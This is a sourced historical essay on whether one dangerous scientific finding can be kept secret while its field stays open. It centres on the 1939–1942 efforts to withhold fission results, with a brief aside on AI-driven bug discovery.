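# Can one dangerous finding be hidden without suppressing its whole scientific field?

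## What would it mean to hide one finding and leave its field open?

Selective secrecy is the practice of withholding one scientific finding while the rest of its field publishes freely. Scientists and governments have tried it in nuclear physics, cryptography (the making and breaking of codes), influenza research and, most recently, work on how quantum computers could break codes. The withheld finding may be a single number, or an idea that fits in a sentence. Other laboratories keep working on related problems, so many capable people are close to discovering it themselves. AI developers now have to consider selective secrecy for some of their own discoveries.

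Governments can also close a field altogether, as the United States did with nuclear weapons. The historian of science Peter Galison writes in *Removing Knowledge* (2004) that the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 made knowledge about nuclear weapons "born secret". It is classified from the moment somebody writes it down, even if the writer holds no clearance, and no official has to judge whether a particular page is dangerous. Selective secrecy requires that judgement for each finding. Some selective secrecy existed even within nuclear physics. In 1950, Galison notes, American physicists could say publicly that a neutron striking certain heavy nuclei might release a gamma ray, but not how likely the reaction was.

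Scientists also keep quiet before publication for ordinary reasons, such as to repeat the experiment, finish a patent application, or stop a rival from getting there first. Such silence ends when the paper comes out, as everyone involved wants. The physicists who held back results on fission (the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei) before the United States entered the Second World War instead wanted to keep those results from German scientists for as long as the danger lasted.

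Official advice in the United States has favoured the selective approach for decades. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended that research and early development generally stay open and that classification concentrate on the stages near design and production. Its members, including the physicist Edward Teller, thought the Pentagon could cut the amount of classified technical information by perhaps 90 percent and guard the rest more strictly. A September 1985 policy statement (Reagan Library, 1985) similarly said that the products of fundamental research at universities should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that classification should be used wherever national security required control. Actual practice ran contrary to this advice. Galison cites about 33 million classification decisions in 2001 alone, nearly all for documents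 that drew on material already classified.

### Measurements, ideas, methods and existence facts

A measurement is a value found by experiment, such as the melting point of a new alloy. Anyone with a sample and a good furnace will get the same number. An idea is an insight that a person can reason out. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener mentions geometric perspective in painting, which was new and exciting when Dürer and Leonardo used it and which any commercial artist can now use to draw a calendar.

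A method is a working procedure, like the glassmaking formulae that Venice guarded. Wiener recalls that the Venetian state had emigrant craftsmen murdered to keep its monopoly of certain trades. The state was probably protecting, in part, the craftsmen's tacit knowledge, which is skill gained by practice that a stolen recipe would not have contained.

The existence fact is the knowledge that something can be done, without knowledge of how. Wiener compares it to codebreaking, where the most valuable thing to know about a message is that it is not gibberish, since senders sometimes mix in meaningless text to waste the codebreaker's time. He thought a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" towards it. The figure is a guess, but the effect is plausible, because the scientist and whoever pays for the work no longer have to worry that it is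 hopeless.

None of these is a secret in the everyday sense. The physicist Louis Ridenour explained the difference to a Senate committee in 1946. If he thought of a number and kept it to himself, he said, nobody could ever work it out, but if he withheld a property of uranium, other people could still measure it and he would only be refusing to help them. Arvin Quist's *Subjective and Objective Secrets* (1993), a chapter of a handbook on US classification, uses the testimony to illustrate a general distinction, which it traces to a 1945 article by Ridenour. A subjective secret, such as the date of an invasion, is short and anyone can understand it, and its owner can change it if it gets out. An objective secret is a fact of nature or a technique that exploits one. It usually takes long reports to convey and a specialist to understand. Its owner cannot change it, and any competent group with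 the right equipment can find it.

Quist's description of objective secrets fits methods best. Several techniques can usually exploit the same fact of nature, so a second group may arrive at a different procedure and will still need skilled workers and materials. A measurement may be a single number, which is much easier to pass on. An existence fact is even harder to protect, because it is as short and easy to grasp as the date of an invasion, but nobody can change it after it leaks. The Defense Science Board's task force believed that no truly important discovery of this sort had ever stayed secret, and gave the possibility of hypersonic flight as one example.

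### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Only a few of the many types he names matter here. A data hazard lies in specific detail, such as a blueprint, and people who withhold a measurement or a method are trying to contain a data hazard. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom adds that demonstrating that something is possible can make imitation more likely, so the fact that something can be done also belongs in this category.

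An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous fact, which may already be in print. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm to explore, and this shortens the search. Trying to hide a fact can also draw attention to it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it, though Bostrom considers it rather dull.

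Bostrom classifies the risks but sets aside how common or serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of information. His typology is therefore not enough to determine whether a given paper would help attackers more than defenders.

### How a hidden finding comes out

A hidden finding can become known in several ways. Someone who knows it can leak it, or someone else can steal it. Outsiders can infer it from related publications, from a lack of publications on the subject, or by inspecting a product that uses it. Another group can also discover it independently.

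The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. In *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, an appendix to the same handbook, Quist multiplies that number by a constant to estimate the chance that somebody deliberately passes the secret to a foreign government. He puts the constant at about 1 in 100,000, based on publicly reported spy cases, so a secret shared by 1,000 people has roughly a 1 percent chance of betrayal. He takes careless slips to be ten to a hundred times as common as disloyalty, though most of them never reach an adversary. He warns that his figures may be wrong by a factor of ten. The proportionality matters more than the constant, and it is the argument for compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people hold all of it. Even strict controls can fail against a determined thief. The Defense Science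 Board's task force noted that the Soviet Union learned very quickly about American wartime work on nuclear weapons, even though it was very highly classified.

Outsiders can also work out a secret from clues. Several facts that are harmless on their own may reveal it when combined. Until 1955 the US government classified even the price of highly enriched uranium, presumably, Galison suggests, because the price could help reveal how producers made it. A gap in the literature can also be a clue, if a productive group suddenly stops publishing on its best subject.

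Anyone who buys a product can examine it. Trade secret law in every US state allows a competitor to study an item to learn how it works, according to the American Bar Association's handbook chapter *Reverse Engineering* (2017). Armies have no legal means of stopping an adversary from studying their weapons. Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information* that officials can generally declassify much about a weapon system once it is in the field, because an adversary can then watch it operate and infer a good deal of the rest.

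Independent rediscovery requires no contact with the secret, so guards and oaths of secrecy cannot prevent it. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Vulnerability Rediscovery*, give the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL. It went unnoticed for three years until a Google researcher and a separate team found it within a few days of each other.

### A simple model of rediscovery

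A short formula makes clear how much the life of a secret depends on the number of people looking. It is illustrative only, and the numbers below are invented. Suppose that *k* groups work in the field and that each has the same constant rate *r* per year of reaching the hidden finding. The chance that any one group has not found it after *t* years is exp(−*rt*). If the groups work independently, the chance that none of them has found it is the product of *k* such terms:

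P(still hidden after *t* years) = exp(−*krt*)

Expected life = 1/(*kr*)

If four groups each find the result at a rate of 5 percent a year, the combined rate is 20 percent a year and the secret lasts five years on average. The actual time varies widely, with an 18 percent chance that somebody finds the result in the first year and a 37 percent chance that it is still hidden after five. Suppose an announcement with no technical detail, perhaps only that the result is possible, draws in new competitors until there are forty groups. The average then falls to six months. If Wiener was roughly right, and knowing that an answer exists also doubles each group's speed, the average falls to three months.

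| Groups searching | Rate per group | Expected life | Chance still hidden after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% a year | 5 years | 82% |
| 40 | 5% a year | 6 months | 14% |
| 40 | 10% a year | 3 months | 2% |

Leaks and thefts add to the combined rate. In the four-group case, a further 5 percent a year from leaks would shorten the expected life from five years to four.

Real fields break the assumptions. Groups share information at conferences and through staff who change jobs, so one group's partial result can speed up all the others. Rates change as instruments improve. Some groups lack the equipment, so a count of forty may include only six that could do the work. A group that succeeds may also keep its result secret, in which case the finding has spread without the public knowing.

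Software flaws offer a rough check on the constant-rate formula. Researchers at the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 "zero-day" flaws, which are flaws unknown to the software's supplier. According to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017), the flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, with a quarter lasting less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5. With the same average, a constant rate would give about 2.0 and 9.6 years. The formula fits the long-lived flaws well but predicts too few short-lived ones, probably because some flaws are much easier to find than others. Logan Brown, who heads a firm that sells such flaws, disputed the average in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, putting it closer to one year, with a maximum of three.

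Rates can also jump for everyone at once. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Tarreau wrote that the kernel's security list used to receive two or three reports a week, but by spring 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day. Two people reporting the same bug, which had never happened before, had become a daily event. The cause was AI tools that search code for flaws. Under coordinated disclosure, people who find a flaw first tell those who can fix it, and tell the public only after a delay called an embargo. On the oss-sec mailing list (2026), where developers discuss the security of open-source software, one participant described independent groups finding the same flaw within the embargo period. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost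 entirely unmanageable* quotes Torvalds, the kernel's creator, as saying that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". In the formula, *r* has risen and the groups are no longer independent, because people who run the same tool on the same code tend to find the same things in the same week.

### Two tests for every case

One test is whether the finding stayed hidden long enough to matter. Quist describes classification as a way to "buy time", and how much time is enough depends on the purpose. A few weeks may be enough for a software flaw that awaits repair, while a wartime secret may have to last until the war ends. The Defense Science Board's task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and advised against relying on more than one year for anything vital. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research,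 thought such pessimism contradicted the facts. In a 1948 speech that Quist quotes, he pointed to the years of American work on detecting submarines with pulses, which had stayed secret until the war came. Neither the task force nor Bush gave a count of cases.

For the field to carry on, scientists both inside and outside the secret must be able to publish, check one another's results and build on them. Wiener writes that during the war, a type of integral equation he had helped to solve came up in his own work and in at least two unrelated military projects. The projects had different levels of secrecy and no way to share results, so each team had to make the discovery for itself. He put the delay at six months to a year, and probably a good deal more. He doubted that an enemy who had obtained the work could easily have done as much damage with it.

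## Could physicists agree to hold back results on fission?

In the spring of 1939, a few physicists tried to keep a single measurement out of print while the rest of nuclear physics carried on. The measurement concerned fission, which the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered in uranium a few months earlier. When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, an uncharged particle found in nuclei, it can split into two lighter nuclei and release a great deal of energy. If the split also frees neutrons, they can split other nuclei, which free more neutrons in a chain reaction.

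Many of the new neutrons escape or are absorbed by a nucleus without splitting it. A chain reaction keeps going only if the average number of neutrons freed per fission, multiplied by the share of them that cause another fission, is at least one. Half of the neutrons have to cause another fission if each fission frees two, but a quarter is enough if it frees four. In January 1939 nobody knew whether fission freed any neutrons, and the prospects for both power stations and bombs depended on the answer.

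### Szilard's plan

According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler came to power, thought of the chain reaction in September 1933 as he crossed a London street. The historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how Szilard took out a patent and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. In 1935 Szilard wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. He predicted that many people would think such a step premature until it was too late to take it.

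Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted money, because he had patented his physics. In December 1938 Szilard gave up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard about fission and cancelled the request.

By then Szilard was in New York, where the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University was Enrico Fermi, a refugee from Fascist Italy. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls asking a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to tell Fermi that the matter ought to stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and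 Fermi both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down an unlikely danger and to Szilard meant assuming the danger was real until someone had ruled it out.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was likely to look for the neutrons too. In the letter, which survives in their correspondence, he warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He made no definite request. He wrote that physicists in America were discussing whether to stop publication but had reached no conclusion, and that he would send a cable if they did.

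Joliot did not reply. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi had also written to him. Fermi said that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and asked for help for another Italian refugee, but he did not mention secrecy. Weart points out that the French had every reason to think Fermi would publish first if they waited. When weeks went by without a cable, they assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea.

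In New York, Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent some radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn needed only an afternoon to detect neutrons from fission. Fermi's group found them with a different experiment. On 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea because he regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he said that "after all this is a democracy" and that he would accept the majority's wish. He arranged for the journal to delay printing them.

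Almost at once they learned that Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because the French had not yet published how many neutrons each fission releases. He also argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would have to agree to withhold his results too, since they would see his work without sharing their own. Szilard was assuming that a laboratory gains more from seeing its rivals' data than from publishing first, but in Paris the opposite was closer to the truth. He did not persuade Fermi, and they left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

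### The telegram of 31 March

While Pegram hesitated, Szilard and his friends went ahead. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré who knew Halban well, signed a telegram to him on 31 March saying that the American authors had agreed to delay their papers and asking whether Joliot would do the same. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Meanwhile, the authors would circulate manuscripts among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

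Publication in a journal normally announces a result and establishes who found it first. Under Weisskopf's proposal, a dated submission would still prove priority, but the announcement could wait. This would have protected a physicist's claim against others in the pact, but much less against an outsider who published the same result, because most readers would learn of the result from the outsider.

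Weisskopf also cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, to ask whether *Nature* and the *Proceedings* of the Royal Society would cooperate. Blackett and his fellow British physicist John Cockcroft promptly promised support and expected both journals to join. Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian in Szilard's circle, wrote to the physicist Paul Dirac asking him to help Blackett, and admitted that the Americans were uneasy about delaying publication while others published.

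The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts. He cooperated anyway and drafted instructions to his institute in Copenhagen. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold its future papers. The organisers also brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, who could put them in touch with any other author interested in fission neutrons. Within days they had most of what they needed, but the French had not agreed.

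### Why the French refused

The French cabled around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron, released some seconds after fission and too scarce to sustain a chain reaction. He added that the Washington group had now promised to cooperate, and asked again whether the French would wait. Joliot replied that he had studied the question and thought it best to publish now.

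The press report had more influence than it deserved. On 16 March Science Service had mistakenly described the French discovery as a confirmation of what the Washington group had already announced. In Paris it looked as though the Americans were claiming the result and leaking the important facts while asking others for silence. Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Smyth also lists Fermi among the physicists behind the early efforts to restrict publication, but does not mention how hard Szilard had to work to persuade him.

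Joliot gave his own explanation in a letter to Szilard on 19 April. He understood the reasons for delay and agreed with the principle of a pact. But other laboratories were working on the problem, and scientific journals and newspapers had already explained what a chain reaction could do. He wrote that an agreement could be effective only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the question.

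Joliot said these were his only reasons. The French physicists later recalled others, which Weart collected from interviews and testimony. They feared that rivals who published would overshadow them, making it hard to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially when the request came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight. They also doubted that manuscripts passing privately between four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. Although they recalled these reasons years afterwards, they are plausible additions to Joliot's account, because a scientist would leave worries about money and priority out of a polite letter to a competitor.

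Joliot's condition was impossible to meet because some of the laboratories capable of taking up the question were in Germany, and the pact was meant to keep German physicists from learning the answer. A narrower agreement could still have delayed them if the results were hard to reproduce. The French believed that physicists everywhere were looking for the neutrons, but Weart found that only Columbia was running a similar experiment at the time. In terms of the simple model of rediscovery, Joliot assumed there were far more groups than there were, which made silence seem pointless.

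A misunderstanding also pushed Pegram towards publication. Szilard had told the physicist Maurice Goldhaber about the Columbia results and sworn him to secrecy. When Rabi visited Urbana, Illinois, and found that Goldhaber already knew, he concluded that the news was out. Anyone who wants a secrecy pact has to tell the people who might break it, and to an outsider this can look like a leak. After the French refusal, Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers appeared in the *Physical Review* of 15 April.

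### The number and its consequences

On 7 April, the day of the last cables, the French sent *Nature* an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, which was published on 22 April. The true value is about 2.5, and the Columbia physicists had put it at about two. Szilard still considered two "almost certain" in a *Memorandum* (1939) written the day after the French paper came out. With two neutrons per fission, a chain reaction looked barely possible. The French paper alarmed people most, but its estimate was too high and made a chain reaction look easier than it was.

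Weart traces several government programmes to the paper. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. The paper may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, though Weart is less sure of this.

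It is harder to say how long these programmes would have waited if Joliot had agreed. Two laboratories had discovered the neutrons within weeks of each other, and the discovery of fission itself was public. Between June 1939 and February 1940, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union each concluded, without publishing, that a reactor would work if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons down. Their speed suggests that a pact would have delayed the programmes by months rather than years, although they were building on results published in spring 1939 and might not have found the neutrons as quickly on their own. Even a delay of months might have mattered, because war was only five months away.

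Szilard thought physicists could still agree to hold back results. In July he wrote to Joliot that "the really dangerous questions" had not yet come up, and that physicists might later halt certain kinds of publication as a second line of defence. Meanwhile, papers kept appearing, and by early October 1939 journals around the world had published almost a hundred articles on fission, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*.

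### Censorship through the journals

The outbreak of war in September 1939 led scientists in France, Germany and Britain to withhold their work on fission by the end of the year. Physicists in neutral countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, still published almost as before. But an American who withheld a result no longer had to fear that a Paris laboratory would soon publish the same one.

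Szilard began with his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on chain reactions and asked Tate not to print it until further notice. In his covering letter, Szilard (1940) explained that the government had shown some interest in the subject and that it would be courteous to consult Washington first. But according to his reminiscences, he had heard nothing for months from the government's uranium committee, which had existed since October, and he planned to publish unless the government asked him not to and took some action on uranium. Albert Einstein backed him in a letter meant for the White House, pointing out that the paper would appear unless somebody held it up. The committee met again in April and asked Szilard to defer publication. His threat to publish had given him some influence over officials who had been ignoring him.

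He also told Lyman Briggs, the committee's chairman, that nobody should ask physicists who had not yet made a name to give up publishing without compensation, and he suggested a special fund to supplement their salaries. Briggs's committee left the matter to the physicists. At its April meeting, an admiral suggested that they censor themselves as they thought necessary. Around that time, Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student in Fermi's circle, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof, and Pegram asked Fermi to keep a measurement on carbon secret.

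Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned these scattered requests into a system by proposing that the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, set up a committee to control publication in American journals. Smyth dates the proposal to a meeting in April 1940, while Weart places it around the beginning of June. According to the National Academies' history, Breit made the proposal in the spring and the Council formalised the committee in June, so Smyth and Weart may be describing different stages of one process. NIST, the successor to the US standards agency that Briggs directed, likewise dates effective control of the journals to after Germany invaded Denmark and Norway that April.

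On either date, Breit acted before the event that did most to win over the doubters, the publication of a letter in the *Physical Review* on 15 June. In it, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reported a new element that forms when uranium absorbs neutrons. They had not seen how their work bore on fission, but other physicists had, and protests came from as far away as Britain. France was collapsing in the same weeks. Ernest Lawrence, also at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

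When an editor was unsure about a paper, he sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Luther Eisenhart, who chaired the main committee. Breit usually circulated it by post to a subcommittee that included Pegram, Wigner, Briggs and the chemist Harold Urey, then told the editor whether to publish. A limited number of researchers could still see the sensitive papers. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, in a book or otherwise, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

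Pre-publication review needed far fewer people to agree than the 1939 pact had. Szilard had sought a promise from every laboratory in several countries, and a single refusal could ruin the plan. Breit needed only the editors in one country to agree, and a paper would still go through review if its author had never heard of the committee. The request now came from the National Research Council, and prominent American physicists supported it. Foreign competitors had also mostly stopped publishing.

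Smyth stresses that the arrangement was purely voluntary, and Weart that physicists ran it without government participation. But according to the Nuclear Museum, Vannevar Bush, who took charge of the government's new defence research committee in June 1940, blocked further articles on uranium. The accounts are compatible. No law bound the editors, but by November Bush's committee was paying for Columbia's uranium research, and a physicist who depends on such a contract is not entirely free to publish against the funder's wishes.

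### The withheld papers and their authors

Neither Smyth nor Weart says how many papers Breit's subcommittee reviewed or withheld. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) gives the nearest figure. It reports that in March 1946 Tate sent to press a list of 18 letters and articles that their authors had voluntarily withheld during the war. The total is probably higher. Szilard's paper of February 1940, for instance, became an internal government report, which officials declassified after the war. Nobody can count the papers that physicists never wrote because they knew they could not publish them. Smyth notes that so many physicists moved into war work that the committee almost stopped receiving papers.

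Tate asked the authors whether they still wanted to publish, and they did. He also consulted Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, who thought further delay would only hold back research but wanted to check every possible way because of the "spy scare hysteria" of the time. Richard Tolman, who had chaired the wartime project's declassification committee, advised that an article belonged to its author and that neither author nor editor had a legal duty to ask permission, though he thought it prudent to ask. Many of the papers came out in the April 1946 issue.

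Breit's promise of later credit therefore held, at least for these authors. Two of the letters reported the discovery of plutonium and reached the journal in early 1941, so their authors waited about five years. Two of those authors, Glenn Seaborg and McMillan, shared a Nobel Prize in 1951. Waiting was easier for them because colleagues inside the secret project knew what they had done. A student looking for a first job outside the project would have had less to show an employer. No one appears to have created the fund that Szilard wanted.

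### From one number to a whole field

Szilard's original aim was narrow. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, an outline for his memoirs, he describes wanting America, England and France to keep the emission of neutrons in fission secret. Other work in nuclear physics could have appeared as usual. Breit's subcommittee was also selective in that it judged papers one at a time and passed some as harmless. But Weart describes the result as total censorship of American fission research within a few weeks, and the National Academies' history reports an almost complete halt to publication on nuclear physics. Readers of the open literature could no longer follow the field or check its results, but the sudden gap was itself a clue, which a Soviet physicist later noticed.

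The system also spread beyond fission, as the main committee covered every subject of possible military interest. Within a year, 237 journals had agreed to cooperate. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that was not secret. According to TIME's *Science Hush Hushed*, physicists read only 50 papers at a 1942 meeting of the American Physical Society in Baltimore, instead of the usual 150 or more. Censorship explains only part of the decline, since many of the missing speakers were working on weapons or radar and had no open research to present.

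## Did it matter more to withhold a measurement or an idea?

Among the results that American physicists kept out of print in 1940 were a measurement and an idea. At Columbia, Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi had measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. At Princeton, Louis Turner had reasoned that a nuclear reactor would turn common uranium into a new element, which could probably undergo fission too. A German physicist could repeat Turner's reasoning using only published papers, but he needed a laboratory and a large, pure sample of carbon to repeat the measurement.

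### The carbon measurement

A reactor keeps a chain reaction going under control. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. A good moderator absorbs hardly any neutrons. The main candidates in 1940 were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare heavy form of hydrogen. Graphite was an ordinary industrial product, but only one plant in the world, in Norway, made heavy water in quantity.

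Physicists state the chance that a nucleus will absorb a neutron as an area, called a cross section, as if the nucleus were a target. Carbon's cross section is so small that they give it in millibarns, or thousandths of a barn, and a difference of a few millibarns determines whether a graphite reactor can work. In April 1940, Anderson and Fermi measured it as 3.0 millibarns, using about four tons of graphite. By June, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the Columbia group had concluded that a mixture of graphite and uranium was probably the easiest way to get a chain reaction.

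Pegram asked Fermi to keep this carbon value secret. Szilard had asked first, and Fermi had lost his temper and called the idea absurd. Weart suggests that Pegram's request might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In his account, German scientists did their own experiments, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of.

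Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen did the key experiment on graphite in Heidelberg in January 1941. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German uranium project, later blamed it for the project's choice of heavy water over graphite. In a 1967 interview he said that Bothe had left air between the pieces of graphite, that nitrogen in the air had absorbed neutrons, and that his colleagues had believed the result.

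### Bothe's experiment, recalculated

In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025) tested this story against the wartime reports. They translated 13 German documents, compared them with American records, and recalculated the results using modern values and a computer simulation of neutrons moving through graphite.

Bothe and Jensen had built a sphere of Siemens graphite 110 centimetres across, with a neutron source at the centre. They measured the diffusion length, which indicates how far slow neutrons spread before a nucleus absorbs them. Heisenberg had estimated in 1939 that carbon absorbs 3 millibarns, the same figure that Anderson and Fermi later reported, and this implied a diffusion length of 61 centimetres. Bothe and Jensen found 36. A standard formula converts the length into an absorption:

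σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

Here σₐ is the absorption cross section, *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume, σₛ is the scattering cross section (the chance that a neutron bounces off a nucleus) and *L* is the diffusion length. Because *L* is squared, a diffusion length of 36 centimetres instead of 61 means nearly three times the absorption. The graphite's absorption cross section came out at 9.2 millibarns.

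Either the carbon or an impurity was absorbing the extra neutrons. To find out which, Bothe and Jensen burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the ash. If impurities were responsible, the ash should have absorbed about 25 percent of the neutrons, but it absorbed only 7 percent. Another laboratory had told Bothe that it could find no boron, an element that absorbs neutrons very strongly, in a sample of this type of graphite. So he decided that the carbon was responsible. He put its absorption at 7.5 millibarns, give or take 1, and concluded that carbon could hardly serve as a moderator. His colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker had calculated that it would be useless above 7.8 millibarns.

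In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, found boron in the Siemens graphite, and by March 1942 he had narrowed the amount to between six and eight atoms per million. Some of the boron had escaped when Bothe and Jensen burned their sample, so it was missing from the ash. When Park and colleagues put Hanle's figures for the impurities into their simulation, they got an absorption of 7.72 millibarns, compared with 7.68 from Bothe's raw data. Such close agreement between two unrelated measurements rules out Heisenberg's air-gap explanation, since even 1 percent of air would have more than doubled the absorption. Bothe had measured the graphite well but misjudged how much of the absorption came from carbon.

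American and German physicists also shared a mistake from the open literature. They all relied on a scattering value that physicists at Columbia had published in 1935. It was nearly a fifth too low, so the formula overestimated absorption.

| Material | Wartime value (millibarns) | Modern value (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| German graphite, Bothe and Jensen, 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Four American grades, Fermi's group, 1942 | 5.0 to 6.7 | 4.1 to 5.5 |
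| Pure carbon, Heisenberg's estimate, 1939 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Pure carbon, Anderson and Fermi, 1940 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Pure carbon, Bothe and Jensen, 1941 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Pure carbon, repeat measurement in Chicago, 1942 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

Anderson and Fermi's result was very close to the modern value for pure carbon, but Park and colleagues think this was luck. Both grades of graphite the pair could have used absorb more than 5 millibarns because of impurities, and a flaw in their method made the result too low. If Fermi had published it, the nearly correct value for carbon would have been misleading about the graphite that people could buy.

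The worst American grade was clearly better than the German one. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to raw material. American firms made their graphite from petroleum coke, a solid left over from oil refining, and in the winter of 1941–42 physicists found a firm in Pennsylvania whose coke contained unusually little boron. Siemens had received no American coke since January 1940 and came to depend on coal products. German steelworks were also short of coke.

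### What Fermi's group believed in January 1941

Physicists at Columbia ran into the same puzzle before those at Heidelberg did. In December 1940 Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the National Carbon Company, measured the boron in some graphite for Szilard. In early January Fermi tested the ash of that graphite and found less than half the absorption that MacPherson's figure implied. Bothe and Jensen did their ash test at Heidelberg two weeks later.

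Szilard guessed that most of the boron had escaped during burning. MacPherson answered that any loss would be small, for much the same reasons that Bothe gave in Germany. In a funding request that February, Szilard wrote that much purer graphite might turn out to be important, and that work on beryllium or heavy water looked more promising. *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* (2025), a summary from EPJ H, the journal that published the reassessment, goes further and says that the January tests dissuaded Fermi as well as Bothe from graphite. The evidence in the reassessment supports a weaker claim. Szilard was discouraged, but he kept pestering manufacturers about boron until one of them told him that the research he wanted was too large to be worth doing.

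The withheld value may have helped the Columbia group. Szilard knew that Fermi had measured a low absorption for carbon, and MacPherson had detected boron directly, so a hidden impurity was the natural suspect. Bothe had only Heisenberg's theoretical estimate to set against his own data, and he had a report that there was no boron. If he had read in the *Physical Review* that Fermi's group had measured 3.0 millibarns, he might have doubted his 7.5.

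### Would publication have changed the German decision?

Doubt would have led Bothe to look for an impurity, but Hanle found one within three months anyway. Park and colleagues calculate that if Bothe had known of Hanle's result and used the better scattering value he adopted by 1944, he would have arrived at 5.0 millibarns for pure carbon, almost exactly the Chicago figure. The information was already in German reports, but Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's finding directly. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) mentions an army order from early 1940 to keep results secret even within the project, so German secrecy may have hidden more from Bothe than American secrecy did.

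The army officials who reviewed the project did know about the boron. Their report of February 1942 accepted that carbon's true absorption was probably lower than Bothe's figure. They still ruled graphite out because they believed that nobody could make it purer in practice. A better number for carbon would not have changed that belief. The Americans had the number from April 1940, but even with the highest production priority of the war, they did not have a working graphite reactor until December 1942. In a test in May 1942, even with the better Pennsylvania graphite, each generation of neutrons produced only 0.995 times as many as the one before, and a chain reaction needs at least 1.

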